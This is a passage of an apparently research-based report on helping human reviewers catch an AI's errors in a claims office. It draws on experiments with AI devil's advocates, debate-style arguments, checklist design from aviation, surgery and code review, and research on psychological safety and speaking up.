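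Real dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates, and divided the facts so that nobody could identify the best one alone. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members preferred different candidates succeeded significantly more often, even when nobody had preferred the right one, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985, but their experiment was less successful at creating disagreement.

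In the claims office, a reviewer who judges claims before seeing the AI's answer already disagrees with it 1,320 times a month. These disagreements are real, since neither the reviewer nor the AI has been told to object. If the office sends a disputed claim to a third person, that person receives the answers the reviewer and the AI each reached. The experiments suggest that the third person should also talk to the reviewer, since much of the benefit came from discussion.

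When everyone agrees, the office needs another way to produce a serious counter-argument. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where staff who have just chosen a purchase spend several days writing a memo on why it is a mistake, then defend the memo under questioning. She thinks this is about as close to real dissent as an organisation can get by design, though she gives no evidence that it improved the firm's returns. The method would take too long for single claims, but a claims office could use it before deciding, for instance, to stop reviewing small payments.

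### Chiang's experiment with an AI advocate

People who play devil's advocate can feel less accepted by their group. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the job to a language model, partly to spare people that feeling. They also hoped the model would present "genuine opposing viewpoints". Nemeth's results give reason to doubt this, since everyone knew the model was there to object.

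Their 350 participants formed 120 groups, which all started with three people, though some later lost a member. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants who had few previous offences. It was right on 37.5% of the test cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

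GPT-3.5, already an old model, played the devil's advocate in four versions. Each version argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority, and was either static or interactive. The static versions posted three short criticisms at the start. The interactive versions classified each new message and replied only when a participant gave a reason for the position they opposed.

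Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly raised accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about 7 percentage points. This was the only significant result (p = 0.047) among twelve comparisons with the control groups. Surprisingly, the static advocate that argued against RiskComp may have made groups follow RiskComp's correct predictions slightly more often (p = 0.062). Arguing against the majority had no significant effect.

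None of the advocates significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions, which is the most important thing for a review step to do. None of them reliably helped with the Black defendants on whom RiskComp did worst. Chiang and colleagues note that the model had no information about RiskComp's training data. In one group it generated the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but the participants had no means of answering it.

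Groups with the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp had the highest accuracy and wrote about 200 more words than the control groups. Yet their members rated their own performance lowest, and also rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful. An office that judged such a tool by a staff survey might drop the one version that seemed to work.

Participants in some groups decided to ignore the advocate when it repeated an argument, and made fun of it when it kept asking about facts that weren't in the defendant's profile. The advocate was more useful when it corrected a misreading, for example by pointing out that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile.

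### Recommending, analysing or objecting

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a devil's advocate with two other ways of presenting the same AI's analysis. In the study, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, making a first choice before they received any help. The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser highlighted the evidence for and against all three categories and marked the two most likely, without choosing between them. The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the participant's first choice and suggested an alternative, even when the AI's own prediction matched that choice.

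People could sort about 80% of the items correctly without help. When the AI was 90% accurate, the recommender led to the most accurate final answers. When it was 65% accurate, the analyser did, though its advantage was significant only over the devil's advocate. With both AIs, the devil's advocate reduced overreliance compared with one of the other roles and increased underreliance. Participants were also reluctant to keep working with it, however accurate the AI was.

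The better AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so the result on overreliance on it is based on just two news stories. The comparison still suggests that an office whose AI is right 96% of the time should not have it argue against every reviewer. Ma and colleagues propose changing the AI's role according to its confidence, so that it recommends when it is confident and analyses when it isn't. For the 1,000 claims the AI is least certain about, the claims office could show reviewers the evidence for paying and for refusing side by side.

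### Arguments for both answers

An AI can also argue for each answer in turn. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried this as a form of scalable oversight, research into how people can supervise AI systems with more expertise than their own. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An older GPT model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. All participants could question the model at length, but half first read the model's argument for each of the two possible answers.

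Final accuracy was 73% for those who read both arguments and 69% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. People who read both arguments did significantly better on the questions that the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. These participants also moved less towards the model's answer overall. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 3, compared with 5 for the others.

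Recchia and colleagues did not find that the arguments lowered accuracy when the model was right, but an office with a 4% error rate would need to be very sure that they don't. If arguments for both sides raised its catch rate from 25% to 45%, reviewers would catch 80 more errors a month. Wrongly overriding another 80 of the 9,600 correct decisions, or 0.8%, would cancel that gain. An experiment with four questions per person could easily miss such a small change.

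In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to look into when checking its answer. The lists didn't help. Accuracy was 73% for freelancers who had them and 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged that for every question GPT-4 had answered wrongly, at least one of the six items on the list suggested a useful line of research, but often fewer than half did, so freelancers had to know which ones to pursue.

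### Decisions without a right answer

When a decision in a claims office is a matter of judgment, such as whether an illness excuses a late form, a group may follow its most senior member. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of three seniors and one junior, and let the seniors decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group made one decision on its own and another with a language model that posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

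With the counterarguments, satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, as did satisfaction with the process. Psychological safety, the shared belief that speaking up will not be punished, didn't change significantly, and juniors still reported much less of it than seniors. The tasks had no correct answer, so higher satisfaction doesn't mean better decisions. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate groups were the least pleased with their work.

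A follow-up with 96 people, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), also let the junior member send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe. They may have worried that the seniors would guess who had raised the objection, since each group had only one junior.

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes to the city. After a first draft, 15 students reflected on their work, 15 followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI. The AI posted four objections, each from the point of view of someone such as a city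 employee or an older resident. The students then told it what to press harder on, and it posted four more.

Students who received the AI's objections edited 1.9 of their ideas on average, compared with 0.5 for those who only reflected. But students given written instructions edited 1.6, not significantly fewer than those with the AI. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the instructions, which are much easier to provide. The AI's clearer advantage was that its objections were specific. One student had proposed a chatbot that would answer every question. After an objection about older residents, the student changed the proposal so that the chatbot would pass callers on to the city's call centre.

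Eleven of the 15 students used the AI's controls to protect some of their existing ideas from criticism, including plans to use AI. Several felt more confident afterwards because their ideas had been "tested". Han and Martelaro warn that objections invented by a model should not replace asking the people concerned. In a claims office, a reviewer who has answered three weak objections could similarly feel that a decision to refuse a claim had been tested.

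### How often an objection should appear

If an office shows an objection on every claim, most of the objections will be to correct decisions. The table gives the share of objections that would concern a wrong decision under four rules. The third row assumes a program that finds contradictory evidence in 60% of wrong decisions and mistakenly reports it in 3% of correct ones. Those two rates are invented, and the office would have to measure its own. The last row assumes that reviewers decide 90% of claims correctly without help.

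| When an objection appears | Objections a month | Share that concern a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| On every claim | 10,000 | 4% |
| On the 1,000 least certain claims | 1,000 | 20% |
| When a program finds contradictory evidence in the file | 528 | 45% |
| When a reviewer has judged first and agrees with the AI | 8,680 | 0.5% |

Under the first rule, a reviewer who handles 50 claims a day would read 48 objections to correct decisions and two to wrong ones. Within a week, the reviewer would have good reason to skip them all. Doctors in Boston learned to dismiss drug alerts in much the same way. Reading the objections, at a minute each, would also use up the time that review currently saves the office.

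The third rule looks best in the table, but 160 of the 9,472 claims without an objection would still be wrong. Reviewers may come to treat the lack of an objection as approval and stop reading those files. The office therefore has to include these files in its random audits, and it should tell reviewers how many errors the program misses.

Reviewers could instead ask for an objection when they want one. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 336 online workers could request a second opinion while judging text with an AI's help. Those who requested at least one relied less on wrong recommendations than comparable people who never saw a second opinion, without rejecting more of the right ones. This happened only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, perhaps because people pay more attention to disagreement when it is rare. But a reviewer has to suspect a problem before asking, so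 one who accepts the AI's reason on page 7 would see no need to ask.

### The target, the model and the reply

An advocate can argue against the AI's answer or against the reviewer's. If the reviewer has accepted the AI's refusal of a claim, both mean arguing for payment. If the reviewer already disagrees with the AI, arguing against the AI supports the reviewer, while arguing against the reviewer adds to the pressure to defer to the AI, which was already strong enough to make physicians abandon correct diagnoses. The evidence slightly favours arguing against the AI, the only approach that showed any sign of a benefit in Chiang and colleagues' experiment.

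A prompt meant to challenge an AI's decision can end up defending it. In *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose, but do not test, several kinds of objection that a language model could raise to an AI's explanation. Most would encourage doubt about the AI, for example by giving a second interpretation of the same data. But one would have the language model ask users who disagree with a prediction whether the AI might have information about factors that "aren't obvious". A claims reviewer who had read the doctor's letter and wanted to pay would probably take this as a reason to refuse.

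None of these experiments compared an advocate built on the same model as the original decision with one built on a different model. A different model seems safer because it is less likely to repeat the same misreading. The information given to the advocate probably matters more than the choice of model. An advocate that receives only the AI's summary of the file cannot find a letter that the summary leaves out, whichever model it uses. It should have the original documents and the audit results, so that it can point to known faults such as misread handwritten dates. Chiang and colleagues likewise suggest that their advocate might have done better if it had been given information about how RiskComp was trained.

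The office must also decide whether reviewers have to answer objections. Many will ignore them if they can, but if they have to write a reply to each one, they will probably paste in a stock sentence, especially when most objections are wrong. A reasonable compromise is to require an answer only when the objection cites a document, and to let reviewers choose between "changes the decision", "does not change it" and "cannot tell". Choosing "cannot tell" would escalate the claim. Han and Martelaro's students labelled objections in a similar way, and half of their labels were "useful", so they were neither accepting nor dismissing every objection.

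The office can then compare these answers with its audits. If reviewers reject a type of objection 95% of the time and the audits show that the rejections are correct, the office should remove that type. If the audits show that the rejections are wrong, reviewers have learned to dismiss objections that matter, and changing how these objections look or how often they appear may help more than telling reviewers to pay attention.

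### A sound objection and an empty one

Suppose the second letter in the sickness claim is on page 12. A sound objection to the refusal would be:

> The refusal relies on the certificate on page 7, which ends on 3 March. The doctor's letter on page 12 extends it to 24 March, which covers the start of the claim on 10 March. If the letter concerns the same illness, this reason for refusing is wrong.

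An empty objection to the same decision would be:

> The medical evidence may not show the applicant's full situation, and AI systems can be biased. Have all the relevant circumstances been considered?

The first challenge gives the reviewer a page to open and explains what would follow from it. It could still be wrong, because the letter might concern a different illness, but the reviewer could find that out in a minute. The second would fit any refusal in the queue and gives the reviewer nothing to check, so the easiest response is to answer "yes" and refuse the claim.

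In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 people drew up shortlists with an AI that also criticised its own suggestions. The study found that people's experience of a criticism depended partly on whether they could act on it. It didn't measure whether their choices improved.

A model told to object will produce a largely empty objection whenever the file contains no grounds for a real one, or it may invent evidence, such as a letter. The devil's advocate prompt in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), written for groups choosing between job applicants, tries to prevent invention by telling the model to stick to factual differences and forbidding it to make up details about a candidate. It also limits the model to 75 words, but it still requires the model to argue for a rival candidate every time.

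The claims office should allow its program to return no objections. Any objection it returns should include a quotation from the document and the page number. Ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear on that page and, if they don't, discard the objection before a reviewer sees it.

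## Writing a checklist that makes reviewers look for errors

An objection that cites page 12 helps with one claim. A checklist that has reviewers open each document the AI did not cite could lead them to letters like the one on page 12 in every sickness refusal. But a reviewer can also tick six boxes in five seconds. Whether a checklist makes reviewers look for errors depends mostly on how the office words the items and what it accepts as an answer.

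### Confirming a step or looking for a fault

A confirmation checklist reminds people of steps they already know, and they confirm that they have done each one. For example, a surgical team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics. A fault-finding checklist lists places where something may be wrong, and the reader inspects each one. A programmer using one might read every error message in a piece of code to see whether it reveals private data.

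"Medical evidence considered" is a confirmation item, which a claims reviewer who has read only the AI's summary can tick in good faith. A fault-finding item would be "What is the last day that any medical document in this file covers?", which the reviewer cannot answer correctly without reaching page 12. Confirmation items suit steps that people forget, such as enclosing the appeal form with a refusal. They do little to reduce automation bias, because a reviewer who trusts the AI already believes that the evidence has been considered.

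### Challenge and response in the cockpit

Airline pilots have used confirmation checklists for decades, usually in a format called challenge and response. One pilot reads out an item (the "challenge", which in aviation only means a prompt). The other checks the control and gives a set reply, and the first pilot then cross-checks. For the landing gear, the reply is "down, three green", which refers to the three lights that show each gear has locked. Business & Commercial Aviation (2018) describes two ways of using these checklists. Some crews read an item, carry it out and confirm it before reading the next, while others do everything first and then use the list to check their work.

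*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) examines how crews use checklists on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 flights from the cockpit's spare seat and recorded 194 deviations from checklist procedure. In 43 of them, a pilot answered an item without properly looking at it. Flight Safety Foundation describes a captain who replied "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. The first officer noticed that a cargo door was open.

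These lapses were rare relative to the number of checklist items. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman estimated the overall rate of deviations at probably well under 1% of opportunities. The count of 43 is rough because Berman had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. When checklist deviations did occur, crews corrected only 28 of 194, so the list gave little protection once a pilot had used it badly.

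Dismukes and Berman suggest several causes, which they call somewhat speculative. A pilot who set a switch a minute ago may answer from memory, and may confuse this flight with the last one. With enough repetition, the reply can become automatic. Pilots can also look at a control and see the position they expect. Flight Safety Australia reports that pilots told the researchers Degani and Wiener they had seen flaps at 5 degrees when they were at zero. In 2005, the crew of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch during their preflight checks and again on two checklists. The crew lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

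Claims reviewers face the same problem, since they learn to expect the AI's answer to be right because it nearly always is. Dismukes and Berman propose requiring a more specific reply. At one airline, the reply "Checked" to the checklist item "Pressurization" covered four switches and two indicators. They suggest that the pilot instead read out a value, such as "Differential 2.0", which is hard to do without looking at the gauge. They had not tested this, and they warn that splitting one vague item into several specific ones lengthens the list, which makes it easier to miss an item.

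### What surgical checklists did for patients

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the list. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison for 101 hospitals, using three months of operations from each period. It was the largest of the 13 studies in the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

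| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | About 109,000 and 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Deaths almost halved in the 2009 study, while neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 2009 study may have overstated the checklist's effect because it had no comparison hospitals. Any other improvement during those months would have been credited to the checklist, including the extra care that staff take when they know researchers are recording their results.

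Defenders of the checklist reply that many Ontario teams probably did not use it properly. The hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a hospital can report a completed form even if nobody stopped to listen. Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so they could not determine from their data whether teams used the checklist properly.

Ontario may also have had less to gain, because its death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals reached with it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving but not a modest, worthwhile reduction.

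The review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* describes two randomised trials that bear on the dispute. In an Indian hospital, 700 patients had surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths were significantly lower with it, but the total complication rate was not. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and may have carried habits from one group to the other. In Norway, researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order, covering 4,475 operations. Complications fell significantly, but deaths did not.

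The Norwegian researchers left out the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase in which teams had not complied with the list. If teams skip the list when an operation is rushed or going badly, leaving those cases out makes the list look more effective than it is. But the checklist group also had more emergency operations, which would make the list look less effective. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System and the World Health*, a later nonrandomised trial, added lists for the periods before and after surgery. These may have reduced complications. The change in deaths was not significant, perhaps partly because fewer patients died than the researchers had expected.

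The studies make it likely that the checklist prevents some complications when teams actually use it and had been missing steps before. This may be partly because it gets the team to talk, a benefit that a claims reviewer working alone would not get. Ontario's experience is the closer parallel for an office where managers require everyone to fill in a checklist and then count the completed forms.

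### Experiments that counted the errors found

Experiments on diagnosis come closer to measuring how many errors a person notices than surgical studies, which measure what happens to patients. In a 2013 experiment by Sibbald and colleagues, junior doctors diagnosed a heart problem on a simulator and then reviewed their diagnosis with a checklist. The checklist helped those who could examine the simulator again, but not those who had to rely on memory. In another 2013 experiment, Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students either a list of diagnoses to consider or a list of general warnings about biased thinking. On difficult cases, only the list of diagnoses helped.

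Software engineers have measured catch rates directly by planting faults in code. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them professional developers, review 160 lines of code containing two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to a log file, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated method that attackers can break. About a quarter of the participants received no special instructions. The rest were told to look for security problems, and some of them also received either a list of 22 questions or a list of seven that all applied to the code.

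| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 tailored questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

One sentence about what to look for made a very large difference, and neither checklist significantly improved on it. The groups were so small that a tailored list could have raised or lowered the catch rate for the logged password by about 20 percentage points without the effect showing in the results. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a checklist will work just because its items fit the case.

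The participants' comments help to explain the result. An item on the checklist prompted some to go back to the code, where they found the flaw. Others read the list only after finishing their review. Several lacked the knowledge to answer, including one who noticed the outdated method and judged it a good choice. Braz and colleagues also let people answer each question by choosing "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" from a menu, so the experiment tested only specific questions that reviewers could answer without showing what they had looked at. The code had no flaws outside security, so the experiment cannot show whether people told to look for one kind of flaw overlook others.

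Checklists showed no clear advantage in other inspection experiments either. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 43% of the defects when they read however they liked and 35% with a checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. *Using Inspection Technology* (2000) compared checklists with perspective-based reading, in which each inspector reads a design document from the viewpoint of someone who will work from it. Teams using perspective-based reading found 58% of the defects and teams using a checklist found 43%, possibly because reading for a purpose makes it harder to skim.

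The most recent test, *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, 2026), analysed 622 student reviews of classmates' programs at a Munich university. Reviewers with a checklist recognised 45% of the faulty programs as faulty, compared with 33% for reviewers without any aid. The four kinds of support did not differ significantly. The largest assignment also had no checklist group, so the gap may partly reflect which programs each group reviewed. The checklist items were also statements to agree with, such as "The implementation is syntactically correct."

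The same data show a stronger contrast between reviews where students downloaded the program, which let them run it, and reviews where they didn't. Students spotted 71% of the faulty programs in the 35 reviews with a download, against 32% in the others. Keener or better students may have been more likely to download, so downloading probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the result is consistent with the one from the heart simulator, where going over a diagnosis helped only if the doctor could go back to the patient.

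### Few tests with AI output

Hardly anyone has tested checklists for people who review AI output. The nearest experiment from 2025 or 2026 is probably the one by Ghosh and colleagues, in which a question about an AI plan's assumptions did not clearly work better than a plain "Proceed" button. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), which used an AI agent to help review literature, built a checklist by asking the model what types of error it could make and pairing each type with a check, such as comparing the model's paraphrases with the originals. This is a quick way to start, but the model's list of its own faults is a guess until somebody compares it with the errors the model makes.

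Tests on AI reviewers offer some hints, although people may behave differently. In Lijo's test with financial briefs, the AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it could not look up any of the nine figures, 32% when it could look up one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It could not tell a wrong figure from a right one just by reading the draft carefully.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A missing document is easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong, which is a reason to include a checklist item about what the file lacks.

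### Rules for the claims office

Nobody has tested the following rules as a set, and some have better support than others. The best-supported rule is that reviewers should have to go back to the file, so checklist items should require a date, figure or page number instead of a tick. Reviewers can still copy the AI's figure, so the entry box should start empty. If reviewers judge a claim before seeing the AI's answer, they should also complete the checklist before seeing it.

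Each item should be based on a fault the office's AI is known to have. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, gives examples of the kinds of faults to record. In one case, an AI misquoted a paper and then criticised the misquotation. In other cases, it had not read the supplementary files. The claims office can build its own record from its random audits, which will reveal the most common faults but may miss rare ones.

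Time is a stronger reason to keep the checklist short than the experimental evidence, since 22 questions did about as well as seven in the study by Braz and colleagues. If each item takes 20 seconds, a six-item list takes two minutes per claim, or 333 hours a month for 10,000 claims. If each uncaught error wastes ten hours, reviewers would have to catch 33 more errors a month to make up for that time, which would raise their catch rate from 25% to 33%. If they used the list only on the 1,000 least certain claims, it would take 33 hours a month and they would have to catch only three or four more errors.

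The same calculation can be used to decide when to retire an item. Using one item on every claim takes 56 hours a month, so it has to help reviewers catch about six errors a month that they would otherwise have missed. When reviewers stop finding errors with an item, the office should check its audits before removing it, as it would with objections that reviewers keep dismissing. If auditors still find the fault, the item needs rewording. An item aimed at a rare but very harmful error may be worth keeping even if it helps catch fewer errors.

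Lists should also differ by type of case. One airline in Dismukes and Berman's study had ten checklists for different stages of a flight. A claims reviewer checking a payment needs an item about forged or duplicate receipts, but that item would waste time on a sickness refusal. Software can choose the list and leave out the item on handwriting when the file contains none.

### A poor checklist and a better one

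Suppose the office's audits of sickness refusals have found the six faults in the last column below. The first column is the kind of checklist many organisations would write, and the second is a replacement.

| Poor item, answered with a tick | Better item, answered from the file | Fault in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence considered | What is the last day that any medical document covers? Enter the date and page. | It stops at the first certificate |
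| All documents reviewed | Open the documents the AI did not cite. Which one best supports the applicant? Enter the page, or "none". | It overlooks letters that arrive later |
| Dates are correct | Copy the handwritten dates from the certificate. | It misreads handwriting |
| File is complete | Which document would you expect here that is missing? Name it, or enter "none". | It refuses a claim without asking for missing papers |
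| Correct rule applied | Which rule justifies refusal, and which page shows that the applicant fails it? | It cites the wrong rule |
| Decision is fair and unbiased | What does the employer's record give as the last day worked? Enter the date. | It relies on the date in the applicant's form |

The last item on the poor list has no real counterpart because a reviewer cannot tell from a single file whether the system is biased. Checking for bias requires an audit of many claims.

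In the sickness claim from page 7, a reviewer using the poor list would let the refusal through with six ticks. With the better list, the reviewer has to enter "24 March, page 12" for the first item, and then cannot find a page for the fifth. Software could also compare the entries with the decision and hold back a refusal when the medical evidence extends past the start of the claim. A hurried reviewer might still enter "3 March, page 7", but an auditor can see that error and trace its cause, whereas a tick looks the same whether or not anyone opened the file.

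### Signs of ticking without looking

Software can record how long reviewers spend on each item, what they enter and which documents they have open. The table gives invented figures for three reviewers who each answered the second item, which asks about uncited documents, for 50 refusals. Audits have shown that 12% of refusals contain an uncited document that supports the applicant, so a careful reviewer should find about six of these.

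| | Median time on the item | Answered "none" | Opened the uncited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 25 seconds | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Reviewer B | 2 seconds | 50 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Reviewer C | 24 seconds | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Reviewer B is almost certainly answering without looking. Reviewer C takes as long as A and opens everything, so only C's identical answers are suspicious. If 12% of refusals contain such a document, the chance that a sample of 50 has none is about 1 in 600. C may be opening documents without reading them, or may not know what counts as support. For a fault found in only 4% of files, 50 identical answers would be weak evidence of a problem, because an honest reviewer would give them about one time in eight.

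Review times can be misleading. Among the student reviews that Strickroth analysed, the fastest took ten seconds, and eleven reviews consisted of a single word. The slowest lasted more than 16 hours, presumably because someone left the page open, which helped pull the average up to nine minutes, compared with a median of four. Offices should therefore compare medians, and only for similar claims. A longer time also doesn't prove that a reviewer was careful. Students with a checklist took a median of 286 seconds, compared with 169 for those without any aid, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

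An experienced reviewer may also answer quickly because they read the whole file before starting the list, and reviewers who know the office is timing them can wait before they click. The records are most useful for choosing which files to audit. Rereading ten of B's refusals and ten of C's from the first page would show whether either reviewer had missed a letter.

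## Authority, team norms and protection for reviewers who disagree

When auditors find a wrong refusal, they can't always tell whether the reviewer missed a key letter on page 12 or read it and kept quiet. Better screens and checklists help reviewers notice errors, but whether reviewers then challenge the AI depends partly on how they expect colleagues to react and whether they think anyone will act on the challenge.

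### Why reviewers who see an error keep quiet

Most research on this kind of silence comes from hospitals, where the person making the mistake is usually a colleague. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 with clinical experience, 88.3% reported a safety concern in the previous month. While 68.9% had prevented a colleague's error, more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. The last two shares add up to more than 100%, so some trainees had done both, and their silence can't be purely a matter of character.

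Low rank is one reason people don't voice disagreement. When Lee and colleagues let three seniors decide a junior's bonus, juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.7 on a seven-point scale in discussions without AI, while seniors rated theirs at 5.9. The bonus was worth only a few US dollars, and a claims reviewer whose supervisor writes their annual appraisal has more to lose.

People also worry about being wrong. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues asked anaesthetists in Boston what had discouraged them from speaking up during a simulated case. The most frequent answers included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. Uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle for someone reviewing an accurate AI, because a reviewer who disagrees without further evidence is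 usually wrong.

Other reviewers doubt that speaking up will change anything. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, treats the perceived safety of speaking up and its perceived efficacy as separate influences. Even in an office that never punishes a challenge, reviewers may raise few if they reported misread dates in spring and are still correcting them in autumn. Reviewers may also stay silent because they assume someone else will check.

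Reviewers may find it easier to contradict an AI than a surgeon, because an AI can't take offence. But a challenge slows the queue and may embarrass the manager who bought the system. The hospital studies did not involve AI, so they offer possible explanations for why claims reviewers stay silent but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Why better teams may report more errors

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, introduced the usual definition of psychological safety in 1999. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) explain in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* that psychological safety is a belief team members share. The same reviewer may therefore challenge freely in one team and keep quiet in another. In her questionnaire, Edmondson asked, for example, whether the team often held mistakes against the people who made them.

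The idea grew out of a mid-1990s study in which Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected to find fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships, but those units had higher rates of detected errors. She suspected that their staff were more willing to report and discuss mistakes. A second researcher, who didn't know the error rates, then observed and interviewed the staff and found more openness in the units with more recorded errors. Eight units are too few to prove much, and the study could not establish how many errors each unit really made.

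The number of challenges in a claims office is just as ambiguous. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 claims containing 40 errors, and one team challenges 16 of the errors while the other challenges four. A manager who treated challenges as a sign of trouble would worry about the first team, although it let through 24 wrong decisions and the second let through 36. If challenges fall after a new supervisor arrives, either the AI has improved or reviewers have become less willing to speak up. The office would have to audit unchallenged claims to find out which.

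### Rules that make dissent a duty

Some workplaces have rules so that disagreement doesn't depend on individual courage. Crew resource management trains airline crews to use everyone's knowledge, including by asking junior members for their opinions. Shively, Lachter and colleagues trace it to a series of airline accidents that investigators had blamed on the crew. The training later spread to other industries, most notably medicine. The captain still makes the final decision, but a first officer who notices a wrong setting has a duty to point it out.

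Under the two-challenge rule in aviation, a pilot who challenges a colleague twice without an adequate response takes over the task. Hospital staff are more likely to call in someone senior. *Trade-offs between voice and silence*, a study of oncology staff, describes the rule as a conversational technique that combines advocacy (stating a concern) with inquiry (asking for the other person's reasoning).

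Graded phrases help people state a concern more clearly at each step. In the CUS method, a nurse might begin with "I am concerned", move on to "I am uncomfortable", and finally say "This is a safety issue". Without such phrases, people often hint. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, obstetricians made deliberate errors in 13 simulations, and lower-ranking staff mostly challenged them indirectly. The oncology staff also said they used questions and gestures, which their colleagues did not always understand. A claims office should therefore make it easy to register a mild doubt and ensure that someone replies.

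Toyota factory workers can stop the production line. A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches a set point. The worker doesn't need permission or proof to pull the cord, and most alarms cause very little disruption because help comes quickly.

A claims reviewer can hold a decision in much the same way. The two-challenge rule needs more adaptation. Asking the AI again may only produce a more fluent defence of the refusal, so the second challenge should go to a person. If a reviewer cites the letter on page 12 and the supervisor approves the refusal without addressing the letter, the reviewer should have a duty to send the claim to someone outside the team.

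### What speaking-up training has achieved

O'Donovan and McAuliffe reviewed 14 healthcare interventions meant to improve psychological safety or speaking up. The results were mixed, and few of the studies objectively measured whether people spoke up more.

Raemer and colleagues measured behaviour in a randomised trial. One group of 35 anaesthetists attended a 50-minute workshop before a simulated case with three events that called for a challenge, and another 36 attended it afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference at any of the three events. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants challenged a fellow anaesthetist. With groups this small, the trial could have missed an improvement of about 20 percentage points, but the workshop clearly didn't make speaking up normal.

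In an earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues, anaesthesia trainees challenged others more often and more effectively after learning the two-challenge rule. However, the researchers had told them that they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and claims reviewers don't get such a reminder before a wrong refusal.

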